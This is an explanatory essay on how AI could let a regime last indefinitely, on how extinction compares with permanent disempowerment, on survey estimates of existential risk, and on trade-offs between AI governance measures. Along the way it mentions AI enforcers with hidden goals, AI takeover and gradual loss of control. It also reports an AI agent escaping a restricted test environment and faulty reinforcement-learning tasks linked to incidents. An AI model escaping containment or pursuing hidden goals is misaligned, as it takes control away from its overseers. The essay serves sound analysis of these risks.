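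### The arithmetic of survival

If a regime's chance of collapse is *p* every year, its chance of lasting *n* years is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The same arithmetic applies to avoiding nuclear war year after year.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Lasts 100 years | Lasts 1,000 years | Lasts a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Practically zero |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | Practically zero |
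| 1 in 10 million | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 90% |

A regime with a 1% chance of collapsing each year would last a century on average, longer than the Soviet Union's 74 years. For a 90% chance of lasting a millennium, its yearly chance of collapse would have to be about a hundred times lower, and for the same chance of lasting a million years, about a hundred thousand times lower. To reduce the risk that much, a regime would have to remove nearly all the causes of collapse, including some that nobody has thought of.

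### How AI could keep a regime going

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it technically feasible to build an institution that lasted for millions of years. By AGI they mean AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They mostly claim that people could build such an institution, not that anyone is likely to. They allow that perhaps almost nobody would want an institution whose goals they could never change.

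To last indefinitely, a regime would first need a detailed record of what its rulers wanted. Written laws leave gaps, and nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible what they would have thought about a new technology. But rulers could store an AI system that had spent years learning how they would judge many kinds of cases. They might even store digital copies of their own brains.

The regime would then have to preserve that record exactly. It could keep several copies, compare them regularly and correct any that differed from the majority. Suppose, as an invented example, that each copy of one digit has a 1% chance of being wrong at each check, and that errors are independent. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is:

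3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003

That is about 1 in 3,400, and with five copies it falls to about 1 in 100,000. Real computers are much more reliable than this, so a modest number of copies could preserve the record for an extremely long time. Storing the copies in different parts of the world would protect the record from fires and earthquakes.

AI systems would also have to enforce the rulers' wishes. If they replaced soldiers, police and officials, as they might in an AI-enabled coup, the regime would no longer depend on people who could grow old, lose faith or plot against it. This would probably do more to preserve the regime than keeping the dictator alive. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis in which Anders Sandberg found that abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power only four years longer.

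Enforcers would have to learn about the world to do their jobs, and what they learned might change their goals. The regime could limit this by regularly resetting them to a state it had already tested. Some enforcers would need a long memory for their jobs, so other AI systems would have to supervise them. For important decisions, the regime could start fresh copies of the original system, explain the situation to them and follow the majority.

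The last requirement is that no outside rival can overthrow the regime. Finnveden and colleagues assume that the regime already has far more military and economic power than anyone else. It would still have to stop people from building powerful weapons or founding independent settlements in space. At the extreme, it could assign an AI system to watch each person all the time. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain, so watching eight billion people would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the world's output. If the price fell a hundredfold, the cost would be $7 trillion a year. Prices have fallen by a factor of somewhere between 6 and 300 per decade. Finnveden and colleagues also think much less surveillance would probably be enough.

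They think the arguments about storing goals and keeping out rivals are solid. They are less sure that AI systems would adopt the right goals and keep them. They know of no credible objection to complete stability, but can't show that they have ruled out every source of change.

### Reasons it might change or collapse anyway

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortal rulers or AI systems would have stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that cities, firms and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change. Software doesn't age either, but it "consistently rots". These are good reasons to think that immortality isn't enough to keep values stable. They are weaker evidence against the more elaborate scheme in *AGI and Lock-in*, because no city or firm has been able to bring back exact copies of its founders and ask them what to do. Software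 also stops working largely because the technology around it changes, and a world regime could halt technological change.

The founders might disagree before they had fixed any goals, and each might fear that the AI would really serve one of the others. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that they could design it together to enforce a compromise, perhaps starting with loose arrangements and tightening them over time. A lone dictator would avoid this problem but might change his mind. If he kept the power to rewrite the AI's goals, he could one day liberalise the regime, or someone could persuade or trick him into doing so. Giving up that power would bind him for ever to the goals he had at the time. Many dictators would probably keep it, which would make their regimes less permanent.

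Even perfectly stored goals need interpretation. Suppose the rulers told their AI to keep the party in power, and ten thousand years later two groups both claimed to be the party. Fresh copies of the original system would have to learn a lot of history before they could decide between them, and their answer might depend on the order in which they learned it. The regime could brief several copies differently and compare their answers. If the copies disagreed, it could choose the option that seemed least dangerous and prevent its AI systems from considering the question again. Finnveden and colleagues note that a sufficiently fearful institution could even stop all progress in philosophy.

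A majority vote corrects only the errors that copies make independently. If the original system had misunderstood its rulers, every copy would misunderstand them in the same way, and the regime would preserve the mistake. The AI enforcers might also have hidden goals. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant regime would have an easier alignment problem than companies have now, because it could make do with human-level systems, test them for as long as it liked and ban more capable ones. If the regime still failed to align them, misaligned AI would probably end up in charge. Misalignment therefore makes it less likely that a dictator would get what he wanted, but it gives his subjects little hope of regaining their freedom.

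The regime could also face circumstances it hadn't planned for. Toby Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If a regime faced the same risk of destruction, it would have only a 37% chance of lasting a million years. Finnveden and colleagues expect a state run by AI to do much better. Asteroids and volcanoes threaten the whole world mainly because dust could block the sun and kill crops, but machines could run on nuclear power.

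They are more worried about cybersecurity, with good reason. Keeping identical systems around the world protects a regime against an earthquake, but the systems would share the same flaws, so one successful attack might disable them all. A regime that had banned better AI would at least have fewer capable attackers to fear.

Distant settlements might be harder to control. An order would take more than four years to reach even the nearest star, and a colony could rebel long before the order arrived. Finnveden and colleagues reply that each expedition could carry an exact copy of the regime's goals, so it wouldn't need orders. But if settlements were easy to defend, a colony that broke away would be safe too, and the regime would again have an outside rival. Rulers who feared this might decide never to leave Earth.

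Competition between societies is also the cause of change that technology is least likely to remove, according to Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk. In *Weak point in "most important century": lock-in* (2021), he describes some ways competition might still end. One power might use an early lead in AI to dominate the rest, or the great powers might divide up the galaxy and agree not to attack each other. Karnofsky calls lock-in one of the less developed parts of his argument, but he points out that a free society has to keep avoiding it, since a few years under rulers who want lock-in could be enough to make it permanent.

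### A century or millions of years?

A regime wouldn't need all this technology from the start. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers who are secure for ten years might use that time to secure another twenty, and then use those twenty to secure the next forty.

This changes the arithmetic, because the chance of collapse would no longer be constant. Suppose a regime has a 20% chance of collapsing in its first 10 years, 10% in the next 20, 5% in the next 40, and so on, with the risk halving each time the period doubles. Its chance of surviving every period is:

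0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.65

So the regime would have about a 65% chance of lasting for ever, even though it was fairly insecure at first. That result depends on the risk continuing to fall. If it stayed at 10% in every period, the regime would have a 48% chance of surviving the first seven periods, or about 1,300 years, and only a 17% chance of surviving the first 17, or about 1.3 million years. These figures are invented, but they show why the first few decades could matter so much, since people would have their best chance of removing the regime before it finished building its defences.

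MacAskill is more interested in whether values last than in whether a particular regime does. An event has persistent path-dependent effects if it could easily have gone differently and the difference lasts for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's future. He expects events this century to settle about a third of the uncertainty, measured as variance, about how valuable the future will be. He attributes most of that third to causes other than human extinction or AI disempowering people. The estimate is his own judgement, and he says he isn't confident that the events he discusses will happen.

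By this measure, a regime could do permanent harm even if it eventually fell. It might last only a century but send out ships in that time to claim other stars. If settlements were easy to defend, the settlers could keep them long after the government on Earth had fallen. The regime might also design later generations to share its values. MacAskill thinks that most people in a dictatorship set up after AGI would probably support their leader for this reason, so the rulers might not need to watch or terrorise them. Such a society might no longer be totalitarian, but its people would be no more likely to change it than if it were.

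Without effects like these, even a thousand years of totalitarian rule would leave nearly all of the future open, so Caplan's 5% is not an estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe.

Finnveden and colleagues are most confident about an intermediate timescale of millions of years, because a regime could last that long on Earth without any further progress. To last several billion years, it would have to leave Earth before the expanding Sun made the planet uninhabitable, and it might eventually meet aliens. Hanson expects contact with aliens in roughly a billion years, so he thinks "forever" is the wrong word even for a power that ruled the whole Earth. The difference between a billion years and forever would matter little to the people living under that power, or to roughly forty million generations of their descendants.

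## How these outcomes compare with extinction in badness and likelihood

People who agree that a billion-year tyranny would be an existential catastrophe can still disagree about whether it would be better or worse than extinction. Their answers depend on how much weight they give to future people, suffering, self-government and the chance of recovery. Comparing likelihoods is hard because most surveys have asked about several of these outcomes at once.

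### What would be bad about extinction

The philosopher Torres distinguishes *going extinct*, the process by which people die out, from *being extinct*, the state of the world afterwards. On what Torres calls an equivalence view, only the process can be bad. Eight billion violent deaths would be the worst disaster in history, but if everyone freely decided not to have children, humanity could die out without anything bad happening. On a further-loss view, the empty future is bad too, because it would contain no happiness, science, art or friendship. Torres mostly holds the equivalence view.

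For someone with a further-loss view, the loss of future lives can matter far more than the deaths themselves. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that if humanity lasted another ten million years, with a stable population and lives of a hundred years, 500 trillion people could still live, about 60,000 times as many as are alive now. The philosopher Derek Parfit accordingly thought that the difference between killing 99% of people and killing everyone was much greater than that between peace and killing 99%.

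The two views lead to very different judgments of how bad other catastrophes are. The worst nuclear-winter estimate is about 5.7 billion deaths. Someone with an equivalence view who counted only deaths would consider this about 70% as bad as extinction, while someone with a further-loss view who expected the survivors to rebuild would consider it only a tiny fraction as bad.

They could also disagree about AI successors. If AI systems killed everyone but went on to live wonderful lives, someone who cared mainly about how much happiness the future contained might think little had been lost. On an equivalence view, the eight billion deaths would be just as bad whatever the AI systems did next.

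A few people hold a third view, that the world would be better without humans, because life contains so much suffering or because people do so much damage to nature. Nearly all of them oppose killing anyone to bring this about.

### Could a permanent regime be worse than extinction?

80,000 Hours thinks that stable totalitarianism could be as bad as extinction or worse, because it could trap vast numbers of people in misery with almost no prospect of anything better. Extinction would at least end suffering. If ten billion people a century lived lives worse than never existing, there would be 100 trillion such lives over a million years. A regime might also create AI systems capable of suffering and give them no protection, which could make the number much larger.

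This argument holds only if those lives are, on the whole, worse than never existing, and oppression alone doesn't make them so. Most people who lived under Stalin or Mao wanted to go on living, and many found some happiness in their families and friends. A permanent regime would have to be crueller than theirs to most of its subjects, or torment enough of them to outweigh the rest. Such a regime is possible, but it is a much narrower danger than lasting dictatorship in general.

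The main reason to prefer survival to extinction is that survival almost always leaves some hope of recovery. A regime with a one in a thousand chance of collapsing each year would almost certainly be gone within ten thousand years, which is only 1% of a million-year future. But a regime that kept getting more secure might never fall, and one that did fall might leave behind a population that no longer wanted anything better.

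How much hope is enough depends on how bad the regime is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0 and permanent rule by a very cruel regime is worth −50. If the regime has a chance *q* of falling early and giving way to a good future, survival is better than extinction when:

100*q* − 50(1 − *q*) > 0

That requires *q* to be more than one in three. If the regime is worth −10, *q* need only be more than one in eleven. If it is worth +5, because life under it is good enough, survival is better than extinction even if *q* is zero. Someone who thinks no amount of later happiness can make up for extreme suffering would reject this calculation, and might prefer extinction even if the regime were very likely to fall.

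The loss of self-government is little reason by itself to think disempowerment would be worse than extinction, because extinction would end self-government too, along with everything else.

### MacAskill's case for better futures

Humanity could avoid both extinction and tyranny and still achieve very little of what was possible. In Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives is roughly as important as making sure that it survives. He calls these aims Flourishing and Surviving, and treats the expected value of the future as roughly:

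chance of surviving × value of the future if we survive

Suppose we have an 80% chance of surviving this century, and the future if we survive would be worth 10% of the best one people could feasibly reach. MacAskill says these figures are close to his own views. Guaranteeing survival would add 20% × 10%, or 2 percentage points, to the future's expected value. Making the future as good as possible if we survive would add 80% × 90%, or 72 points, which is 36 times as much. Raising the future's value from 10% to 12.5% would add the same 2 points as guaranteeing survival.

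This result depends mostly on the 10% figure. MacAskill thinks that even a common-sense utopia, with abundance and without today's worst problems, might be worth only a small fraction of the best feasible future. Many people would disagree. If such a utopia were worth 90% of the best future, and we could expect to reach it if we survived, then guaranteeing survival would add 18 points and perfecting the future only 8. People who think a thousand happy galaxies would be only slightly better than one are likely to prefer the 90% figure.

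Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which sets out the model in more detail, adds that a world in need of rescue is probably in bad shape in other ways. Suppose the world is equally likely to be well run, with a 2% risk of catastrophe and a future worth 19%, or badly run, with a 38% risk and a future worth 1%. On average the future is worth 10%. But if someone prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, there is a 95% chance that the world is badly run, so the future they save is worth only 1.9% on average. This seems right about war in particular, because a world that has only just avoided a nuclear war still has the governments that nearly fought it.

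MacAskill regards tractability, or how much difference people could make, as the weakest part of his case. One country can stockpile protective equipment against a pandemic, but rules about outer space or the rights of AI systems would probably need international agreement. Such work could also take years to have any effect, and superintelligence might arrive first. He therefore claims only that Flourishing is in "the same ballpark" as Surviving.

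He classes some dangers that people would live through as failures to survive and others as threats to Flourishing. Permanent disempowerment counts as a failure to survive, but he lists preventing humans from concentrating power as a way to improve Flourishing. In the detailed model, humanity fails to survive only if the future's value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A dictatorship that reduced that value from 10% to 1% would therefore count as survival, even though it destroyed nine-tenths of the value people could otherwise have expected.

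### What the surveys asked

The best-known estimates of existential risk are several years old. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, including 1 in 10 from unaligned AI and 1 in 1,000 from nuclear war. These figures cover unrecoverable collapse and dystopia as well as extinction, so Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* is mistaken in describing Ord's total as a 16% chance of extinction.

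Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in October 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (first published 2024). The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts in 2022 from experts and from "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* gives the answers of 59 attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risk. The newest forecasts, from May and June 2026, are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. They come from a regular survey whose expert panel had 339 members when *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) described it.

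| Who answered | Outcome | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline | 5% |
| 661 AI researchers, 2023 | The same, because people can't control advanced AI | 10% |
| 59 AI safety leaders, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI reduces the population below 5,000 by 2100 | 0.38% |
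| AI experts, 2022 | The same | 3% |
| Expert panel, 2026, assuming slow AI progress | An AI-related catastrophe kills over 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, assuming rapid AI progress | The same | 10% |

Only the tournament had a question about extinction alone. The main question in the 2023 survey combined it with permanent and severe disempowerment, so a researcher who answered 5% might have meant a 5% chance of extinction, or a 0.1% chance of extinction and a 4.9% chance that humanity survives without influence. The answers don't show how many researchers were thinking of a sudden takeover, a dictatorship or a gradual loss of control.

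The 2023 answers are also inconsistent. The median answer was twice as high for extinction or disempowerment through people's inability to control AI as for AI causing those outcomes in any way, even though the first possibility is included in the second and so can't be more likely. Different researchers answered each question, and AI Impacts, which ran the survey, acknowledges in its *FAQ* that answers are sensitive to apparently unimportant choices of wording.

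Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, thinks the survey's wording encourages people to see AI as an existential threat. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he was one of about 20,000 researchers invited to take part, and he declined after reading the questions. About 14% of those invited responded. Grace and colleagues found that most groups responded at similar rates, but worried researchers might still have been more willing to answer within every group.

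Estimates depend at least as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a Harvard event on the subject gave an average of 50.5% on a nearly identical question, compared with 16.2% among the AI researchers. The safety leaders had mostly chosen careers in reducing these risks, and even their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from well-known individuals that range from under 0.01% to 99.9%, and notes that they don't all mean the same thing by "doom".

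AI models' answers vary much less. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), 241 language models were given the survey's question. Their median answer was 10%, and nine-tenths of the answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%. Their similarity is weak evidence about the risk, because the models were trained on much of the same writing and probably picked up the same figures.

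Some people estimate extinction and disempowerment separately. One of the safety leaders put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. A commenter on the survey put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35%, and mostly agreed with Ryan Greenblatt's guess that a takeover would have about a 25% chance of causing extinction. Together these imply about a 9% chance of a takeover that causes extinction and a 26% chance of one that some people survive, which makes survival without control about three times as likely as extinction.

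These forecasts also make AI much more likely to kill a large share of humanity than to cause extinction. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance, and AI experts a 12% chance, that AI would kill over 10% of people within a five-year period by 2100. The superforecasters' figure is roughly six times their figure for extinction, and the experts' is roughly four times theirs. Killing a tenth of humanity would be a global catastrophe, but the forecasters weren't asked whether the survivors could recover, so we can't infer from these figures how likely an existential catastrophe is.

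### Routes without a credible estimate

Nobody has a credible estimate of the chance that gradual disempowerment, lasting totalitarianism, accidental war or ecological ruin will cause an existential catastrophe. Some surveys cover related subjects, but their questions are about milder outcomes.

The median expert in the 2026 panel thought that if AI progressed rapidly, there was about a 25% chance that at least four of the world's ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. Only China and Russia are now. That is worrying, but most authoritarian states are not totalitarian, and the question didn't cover whether these countries would stay authoritarian for centuries.

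In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks in late 2025. Each expert rated only risks they knew about, and could revise their answers after seeing those of others. If governments and companies took no new precautions, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 at an average of 18% from the centralisation of power and 21% from weapons and cyberattacks. With sensible, cost-effective precautions, these averages fell to 11% and 12%, and the average for environmental harm was also 12%.

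"Catastrophic" had a very broad meaning here. It covered more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in financial losses (which a single bad hurricane can cause), or authoritarian lock-in, which Saeri and colleagues admit might be comparable to over 100 million deaths. The figures are useful for comparing worries over the next few years, but an 18% chance of any of these harms is very different from an 18% chance of a permanent world dictatorship.

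The more direct estimates are little more than guesses. They include those from 80,000 Hours and Caplan for lasting totalitarianism, and Andrew Critch's 50% for gradual loss followed by extinction. Ecological ruin has the least evidence, since existing judgements about climate change don't consider an automated economy growing by 30% a year.

A missing estimate doesn't mean the risk is small. Extinction is easier to ask about because forecasters can agree on what counts as extinction, but they would have to agree on what "influence" means before they could forecast its loss.

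### Putting badness and likelihood together

Even good estimates of likelihood would not settle which danger was worse, because a likely but partial loss can matter more than an unlikely total one. Suppose a good future is worth 100 points, and there is a 2% chance of losing everything through extinction. The expected loss is:

0.02 × 100 = 2 points

Suppose there is also a 10% chance of a lasting regime that would destroy half the future's value. Its expected loss is:

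0.10 × 50 = 5 points

The regime is then the greater danger, although extinction would be twice as bad. But if people had an 80% chance of removing the regime and recovering everything, only a fifth of the loss would remain:

0.10 × 0.20 × 50 = 1 point

Now extinction is the greater danger. The two dangers would be equal if the chance of recovery were 60%, so people who agree about everything else could still have different priorities if they disagree slightly about the chance of recovery.

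All these numbers are invented, and the result also depends on how bad the regime would be. The table keeps the regime's probability at 10% and changes only how large the loss would be. The expected loss from extinction is still 2 points.

| Life under the regime | Loss if permanent | Expected loss with no chance of recovery | Expected loss with an 80% chance of recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfortable, but without influence | 10 | 1 | 0.2 |
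| Half as good as it could have been | 50 | 5 | 1 |
| Worse than extinction | 150 | 15 | 3 |

Extinction is the greater danger in the first row, and the regime is the greater danger in the last. The chance of recovery changes the order only in the middle row, so for some people the ethical disagreement matters more than any forecast. Someone with an equivalence view would reject the scale, because most of the 100 points come from people who would never exist if humanity died out.

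Recovery may also be incomplete. If a regime fell only after half of humanity's future had passed, its removal could save at most the other half. The calculation also leaves out the suffering in the meantime, which could be enormous even if everything eventually turned out well.

### Why the probabilities can't simply be added

Adding up the figures for each route doesn't give the total risk, because more than one catastrophe could happen. The experts in Saeri and colleagues' study gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm, and those figures add up to at least 180%, which is impossible for a probability. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one such catastrophe would be at least 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%. But the same careless race between companies could cause several of them, so they probably tend to occur together, and the total could be much lower,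 though not lower than the largest single figure, 21.5%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts for a total and warn readers not to infer one.

Sienicki and Sienicki note that extinction, collapse and permanent disempowerment are different outcomes that can happen together. One can also lead to another. For example, a gradual loss of control could make a takeover easier or leave people unable to stop deadly pollution.

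Suppose the chance of a gradual loss of control is 10% and the chance of a takeover is 8%, and that half of the takeovers would follow a gradual loss of control. The chance of at least one of them is:

10% + 8% − 4% = 14%

Adding the two figures would give 18%, which counts the same 4% twice. There is no single correct way to divide that 4% between the routes. Someone studying takeover and someone studying gradual disempowerment can each reasonably include it, so their estimates may both be right and still add up to too high a total.

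Forecasters also disagree about how much catastrophic risk to attribute to AI. In the 2026 panel, those who attributed most of the risk to AI argued that it was becoming so involved in every other danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought the main dangers without AI were substantial on their own. If AI helped start a nuclear war, one forecaster might count it as an AI catastrophe and another as a nuclear one, even if they agreed about how likely the war was.

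A fast catastrophe can also prevent a slow one. Suppose there is a 20% chance of an early takeover that kills everyone, and a 10% chance that people gradually lose control if that doesn't happen. The overall chance of gradual loss is then 8% (10% of the remaining 80%), and the total risk is 28%. Eliminating the risk of an early takeover would raise the chance of gradual loss to 10%, so the total risk would fall by 18 percentage points instead of 20.

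## Do protections against one danger increase another?

Preventing an early takeover would leave people exposed to a slower loss of control, but only because they would still be alive. Some protections have a worse side effect, because they create power that somebody could misuse. For example, a government able to shut down every dangerous AI project in the world could probably also close every newspaper.

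### One guarded project or many

Some people want all work on the most advanced AI to happen in a single closely guarded project, perhaps run by the US government or several governments. Companies would no longer race each other, so they would have less reason to skimp on safety, and criminals would find it harder to steal the systems. But whoever ran the project would have exclusive access to the most advanced AI, which makes an AI-enabled coup possible. If many organisations have advanced AI, they can check one another, but any of them might cause a disaster.

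Suppose, with invented numbers, that each project has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophic accident and its leader has a 10% chance of trying to seize power. Each rival project has an 80% chance of stopping such an attempt, and all these events are independent.

| Projects | Chance of a catastrophic accident | Chance of a successful seizure of power |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 10% |
| 3 | 6% | 1% |
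| 10 | 18% | Practically zero |

Three projects look safest here. But if each rival had only a 10% chance of stopping an attempt, the chance of a successful seizure of power with three projects would be 22%, because three leaders might try and their rivals would probably fail to stop them. Several projects therefore help only if they are close enough in ability to restrain each other.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively concluded that merging Western projects would do more harm than good. A merger would end the race between American companies but might intensify the one with China, and they weren't sure it would improve security. The Manhattan Project supports their doubts about security. The US Army guarded it closely, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed its designs to the Soviet Union, which tested a close copy of an American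 bomb in 1949. American leaders didn't use their four-year nuclear monopoly to take over the world, which is mildly reassuring, but they still depended on soldiers and voters.

OpenAI says the future will be safer if power is broadly distributed. That may be right, though a company has a commercial reason to oppose a government monopoly.

### Monitoring the whole world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, representing a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from some glass, a piece of metal and an electric current. If only one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, a world of eight billion would contain 8,000 such people.

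Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing things that nearly everyone condemns, no world authority can make countries cooperate, and people's motives vary enough that some would do terrible harm.

One remedy Bostrom considers is to have everyone wear a device with cameras and microphones, with software that alerts the authorities to signs of forbidden work. At $140 per person a year, monitoring eight billion people would cost about $1.1 trillion, or roughly 1% of world output. Bostrom warns that even a government that built such a system without intending to use it would risk what he calls "turnkey totalitarianism".

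This surveillance is almost exactly what a permanent dictatorship would need. The argument for it is strongest if a lone individual could cause a catastrophe with ordinary equipment. But the most advanced AI currently needs large data centres, so inspectors could monitor those instead of people's homes.

That may become harder as developers learn to do more with less computing power. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 calculations each, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. California's 2025 law on frontier AI sets its threshold at 10^26. If dangerous AI eventually ran on a few household computers, governments would have to choose between much more intrusive monitoring and accepting the risk.

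### Taxing AI to pay people

Redistributing AI profits would protect people's incomes, but it would also make them depend on the state. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, by Lucas Irwin, Tung-Yu Wu and Fazl Barez, illustrates this trade-off. A token is a small piece of text, often part of a word, and AI companies already bill many customers by the token. Under a 10% token tax, a company that charged a customer $1 would owe the government 10 cents.

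Cloud companies, which supply the computers that run the models, would count the tokens and report the tax due. If they couldn't verify the count from outside, they would apply a standard rate for that kind of model or, as a last resort, inspect the model. Governments would collect the tax where people use AI, so countries without AI companies would also get revenue.

Irwin and colleagues want governments to adopt the tax while they still need their citizens. That timing might get the law passed, but the tax would give governments an income that didn't depend on citizens' work, so nothing would guarantee that the money kept reaching people.

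The tax would apply only to final customers, so the government would have some reason to keep people rich enough to buy AI services. But automated companies that sold only to each other, like those in Critch's "production web", would pay no tax however large they grew. Without strong privacy rules, a government could also use the cloud companies' records to see who was using AI and how much.

Alaska's experience suggests that such payments might not be secure. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2016, when oil prices were low, Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend by about half, to $1,022, and the state's supreme court later upheld his power to do so. The cut infuriated many voters. Walker abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, and his successor won after promising larger payments, but legislators have usually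 paid less than the old formula would have given. People who had lost their political influence could not even punish the politicians responsible, as Alaskans could.

A token tax could also pay for the investments that Davidson suggests giving people, but it would take a long time. If Americans spent $1 trillion a year on AI services, a 10% tax on that spending would raise about $290 per person a year.

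### Waiting for human approval

Human approval keeps people in control only if they have time to understand what they are approving. In Krueger's two-team model, taking that time could let a less careful rival win. OpenAI says it bore "a real competitive cost" in September when it paused training and testing of its most capable models, after an AI agent had escaped from a restricted test environment. OpenAI is still among the leading companies after that one pause, but it might not be if it had to pause regularly.

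Anthropic is now trying a short, regular pause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve AI so that safety work can keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he set out principles for legislation and promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. Landymore (2026) reports in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that the company also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

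The mathematician Olle Häggström argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that a 14-day wait for each model generation is absurdly short. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that AI is six generations of Claude away from a critical level of capability. Six waits would add only 84 days, and even that overstates the slowdown, because researchers could keep using the previous model during each wait. Häggström compares AI companies to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who needs to stop the car and not just slow down.

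Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Over six generations, this would add 12 to 18 months. A law could impose the same delay on every company in one country, so none would lose ground to the others, but companies elsewhere would still gain ground unless their governments did the same.

Requiring human approval can also give too much power to the person who approves. If every major decision by a government's AI systems needed the president's consent, humans would keep control, but the president would hold most of it.

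### The proposal to limit superintelligence

On 30 November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed in *People must remain in control of the future* that AI companies agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. They argue that the limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit.

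They don't think alignment alone would be enough. Even if AI were perfectly aligned, they write, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). This puts them closer to Kulveit than to Davidson in the dispute over aligned AI.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that OpenAI didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's post, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That criticism is too harsh if the companies later agree on a number, but so far they haven't.

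OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how badly a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability that a model gave to the token that actually came next, then:

loss = average of −ln(*p*)

perplexity = e^loss

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always gave the correct token a 25% chance would have a perplexity of 4, and one that always gave it a 50% chance would have a perplexity of 2. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's figures a week earlier.

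Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss figures and offered to collaborate on shared measures, but explained why loss alone would be a poor basis for a limit. Loss measures only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It doesn't measure the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. The table uses OpenAI's loss figures and Anthropic's internal scores for overall capability, as Faisal reports them.

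| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A rule banning models with a loss below 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, still considers perplexity useful, but notes that it hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Companies also train on different data and split text into tokens differently, so their figures are hard to compare.

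Kaplan adds that a company could make its loss look worse without making its model weaker. He also worries that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make AI behave in ways nobody intended. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a report by the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, mentions Anthropic's evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents. So if companies chose the wrong measure, a limit meant to prevent a takeover could make one more likely.

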